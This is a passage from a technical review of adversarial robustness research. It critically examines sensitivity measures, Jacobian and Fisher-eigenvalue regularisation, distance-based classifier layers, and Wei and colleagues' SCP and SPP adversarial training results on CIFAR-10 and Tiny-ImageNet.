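S-DeepONet reads the heat fluxes in order, and the last few values affect its prediction most. The attack chose the same few values without using gradients. The correlation of 0.99 between sensitivity and number of attacks is limited evidence, because a few inputs that are high in both can produce it even if the other hundred or so are indistinguishable. But the choice of inputs clearly mattered, because random changes to three inputs succeeded only 1% of the time.

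The attacks on POD-DeepONet also changed many heat fluxes, although the network hardly responds to them, with sensitivities around $10^{-12}$. Once the attack had changed the one input that mattered, it used the rest of its allowance almost at random. The correlation of −0.47 therefore doesn't mean that the attacks targeted insensitive inputs.

Roy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on both the concentration and the magnitude of sensitivity. They attribute the moderate success rates of attacks on POD-DeepONet partly to its low mean sensitivity. However, that mean is low mainly because it averages one sensitive input with 101 others that have almost no effect. Their theorem measures magnitude by $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$, which does not average over the inputs. Calculated this way from the table, the magnitude is about 0.030 for POD-DeepONet and 0.039 to 0.042 for the other three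 networks, a much smaller difference than in the means. Concentration explains more of the results. POD-DeepONet was the easiest network to attack when only one input could be changed, and changing more inputs added little because the network barely responds to them. Roy and colleagues add that the network builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how far an attack can distort the result.

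Roy and colleagues compare the attacked prediction with the network's own clean prediction. They do not use the solver to compute the flow after the change, so their success rates do not measure error. Even a perfect network would fail this test wherever the real flow changes by more than 30%. The attack also maximises output movement, so some agreement with the Jacobian is guaranteed by the method.

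### Training networks to be less sensitive

Testing whether lower sensitivity makes a network safer requires lowering it and then attacking the network, since a correlation can't show this. Jakubovitz and Giryes did so in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018). After ordinary training, they continued to train the network with a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With $k$ outputs, this norm lies between the largest singular value and $\sqrt{k}$ times that value, so a small Frobenius norm guarantees that no input direction has a large effect on the outputs.

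Shen and colleagues penalised the largest Fisher eigenvalue instead in 2019, and got a network that resisted OSSA but not a one-step gradient attack. The two-class formula suggests a possible explanation. Training can lower $q(1-q)\|d\|^2$ by reducing the slope, which moves the boundary further away, or by making the network more confident, which need not move the boundary. The ordinary loss already rewards confidence, so scaling up the logits can lower both the loss and the penalty. It would raise a penalty on the logit Jacobian, because larger logits also have larger derivatives. Nobody has shown that increased confidence explains Shen and colleagues' result.

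Reducing sensitivity can also lower accuracy, since a classifier has to respond to the differences between classes. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) examines this trade-off in a network's final layer, which turns a feature vector $z$ into class scores. The usual layer takes the inner product of $z$ with each class's weight vector. The alternative picks the class whose centre is nearest to $z$ in $L_2$ distance.

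Wang defines sensitivity as the relative change in a score when the features change by $\Delta$. For an inner product, it is

$$\frac{\|\Delta\|\,|\cos\gamma|}{\|z\|\,|\cos\theta|}$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and the class's weight vector, and $\theta$ the angle between $z$ and that vector. In a space with many dimensions, most vectors are nearly at right angles, so $\cos\theta$ is small and the ratio is large. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, $\theta$ averaged 67° for the correct class and 90° for the others. The relative change in a distance has no such small denominator. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 with the distance rule kept high accuracy under small APGD attacks that made the usual version collapse.

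The explanation is incomplete, because the relative change in one score doesn't decide the label. A wrong class whose score is close to zero can have an enormous relative change and still be far behind. Expanding the squared distance to a class centre $w_i$ also gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z-w_i\|^2 = z^\top w_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w_i\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every class, so the distance rule makes the same decisions as an inner-product layer with weights $w_i$ and a suitable constant for each class. The difference in accuracy must come from the features and class vectors that the two networks learned, or from how the scores affect the attack's gradients. The second explanation is also a concern for Wang's proposed defence, which combines both kinds of layer and contains a step that obscures the gradients. Wang is aware of this and also tests the defence with attacks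 computed on substitute networks.

### Training on Fisher eigenvectors

Wei and colleagues lower sensitivity by changing the training images instead of adding a penalty. Their main method, structured confidence perturbation (SCP), takes one signed step along the leading Fisher eigenvector and trains the network on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. Their other method, single point perturbation (SPP), takes several steps that raise the sum of the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence.

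These are some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. TRADES trains on clean images and penalizes the KL divergence between the network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. MI-FGSM and PI-FGSM were originally transfer attacks, but here they generate the training images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Median largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87% | 62.37% | 0.1438 |
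| TRADES | 80.72% | 64.93% | 0.3011 |
| MI-FGSM | 81.92% | 64.11% | 0.2257 |
| PI-FGSM | 82.61% | 64.22% | 0.1332 |
| SPP | 81.90% | 70.15% | 0.1131 |
| SCP | 82.69% | 70.47% | 0.0287 |

SCP has the smallest eigenvalue and the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, but the eigenvalue predicts accuracy poorly across the rest of the table. TRADES has twice the eigenvalue of PGD training and is 2.6 percentage points more accurate under attack. SPP's eigenvalue is four times SCP's (0.1131 against 0.0287), but their accuracies differ by only 0.32 points, which is within the sampling error for 10,000 images. Against a ten-step Carlini-Wagner attack, SPP was more accurate, with 60.33% to SCP's 55.25%. SCP's lower eigenvalue therefore brought no clear gain in robustness. SCP trains directly against the eigenvector, so it might lower the eigenvalue more than it raises robustness. Wei and colleagues don't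 report how confident the networks were, which by itself affects the eigenvalue.

The AutoAttack score of 70.47% is also not comparable with leaderboard scores for $L_\infty$ attacks of 8/255, because the test uses an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. SCP trains with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A training step that moves all 3,072 values by that much has an $L_2$ length of 1.74, more than three times the test budget. Spread evenly, the test budget would move each value by only 2.3/255.

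An $L_\infty$ test would be especially important because SCP takes only one step. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM, another one-step method, lost all its accuracy under PGD at the same budget. SCP might avoid this failure, but a test with a much smaller perturbation can't show that it does.

It is also unclear how much of SCP's advantage comes from the eigenvector. SCP led PGD training by 8.1 points under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was also 3.8 points higher. That difference alone would have given SCP a 3-point lead if AutoAttack had fooled both networks on the same share of the images they classified correctly. SCP also trains on clean images, which may account for part of the difference. Replacing the eigenvector with the sign of the loss gradient, and keeping everything else the same, would isolate the eigenvector's effect, but none of the eight attack-based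 baselines is one-step FGSM. Against the strongest of six more recent training methods, SCP's lead was only 1.6 points.

The results for SPP raise the same doubt. Wei and colleagues credit its 7.8-point lead over PGD training to the added KL divergence, but the results barely changed when they varied the weight of that term from 0.1 to 2. At 0.1, the attack is close to ordinary loss maximisation. If it works about as well as the full version, the KL term can't explain most of the lead, and some other difference in training probably does.

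The baselines may also have been poorly trained. Larger networks usually do better with adversarial training, as they did for Mądry and colleagues, but clean accuracy with PGD training fell from 78.87% on ResNet-18 to 75.38% on the larger ResNet-50. With SCP, it rose slightly.

SCP did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. SPP had higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under AutoAttack on all three ResNets, though by at most 1.1 points:

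| Accuracy under AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPP | 24.30% | 23.83% | 24.93% |
| SCP | 23.20% | 23.70% | 24.32% |

SCP sums over all the classes exactly, so having 200 classes doesn't add sampling noise to the Fisher matrix, as Wei and colleagues suggest it does. Their other suggestions are more plausible. They suggest that the networks fit this dataset poorly, and that several small steps can correct a bad direction where a single step can't.

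Wei and colleagues also claim better transfer, but their experiment measures how well the trained networks resist transferred attacks. They computed AutoAttack examples on three ResNet-18s and tested them on DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 networks trained with each method. The SCP-trained DenseNet still correctly classified 94.2% to 94.7% of the images it had got right before the attack. The figure was 90.6% to 93.2% for DenseNets trained with TRADES or the transfer attacks. SCP was also best on the ViT, where SPP was the worst of the six methods for every surrogate. None of the transferred examples came from a Fisher eigenvector, so the experiment doesn't measure how well SCP's own perturbations would fool another network.
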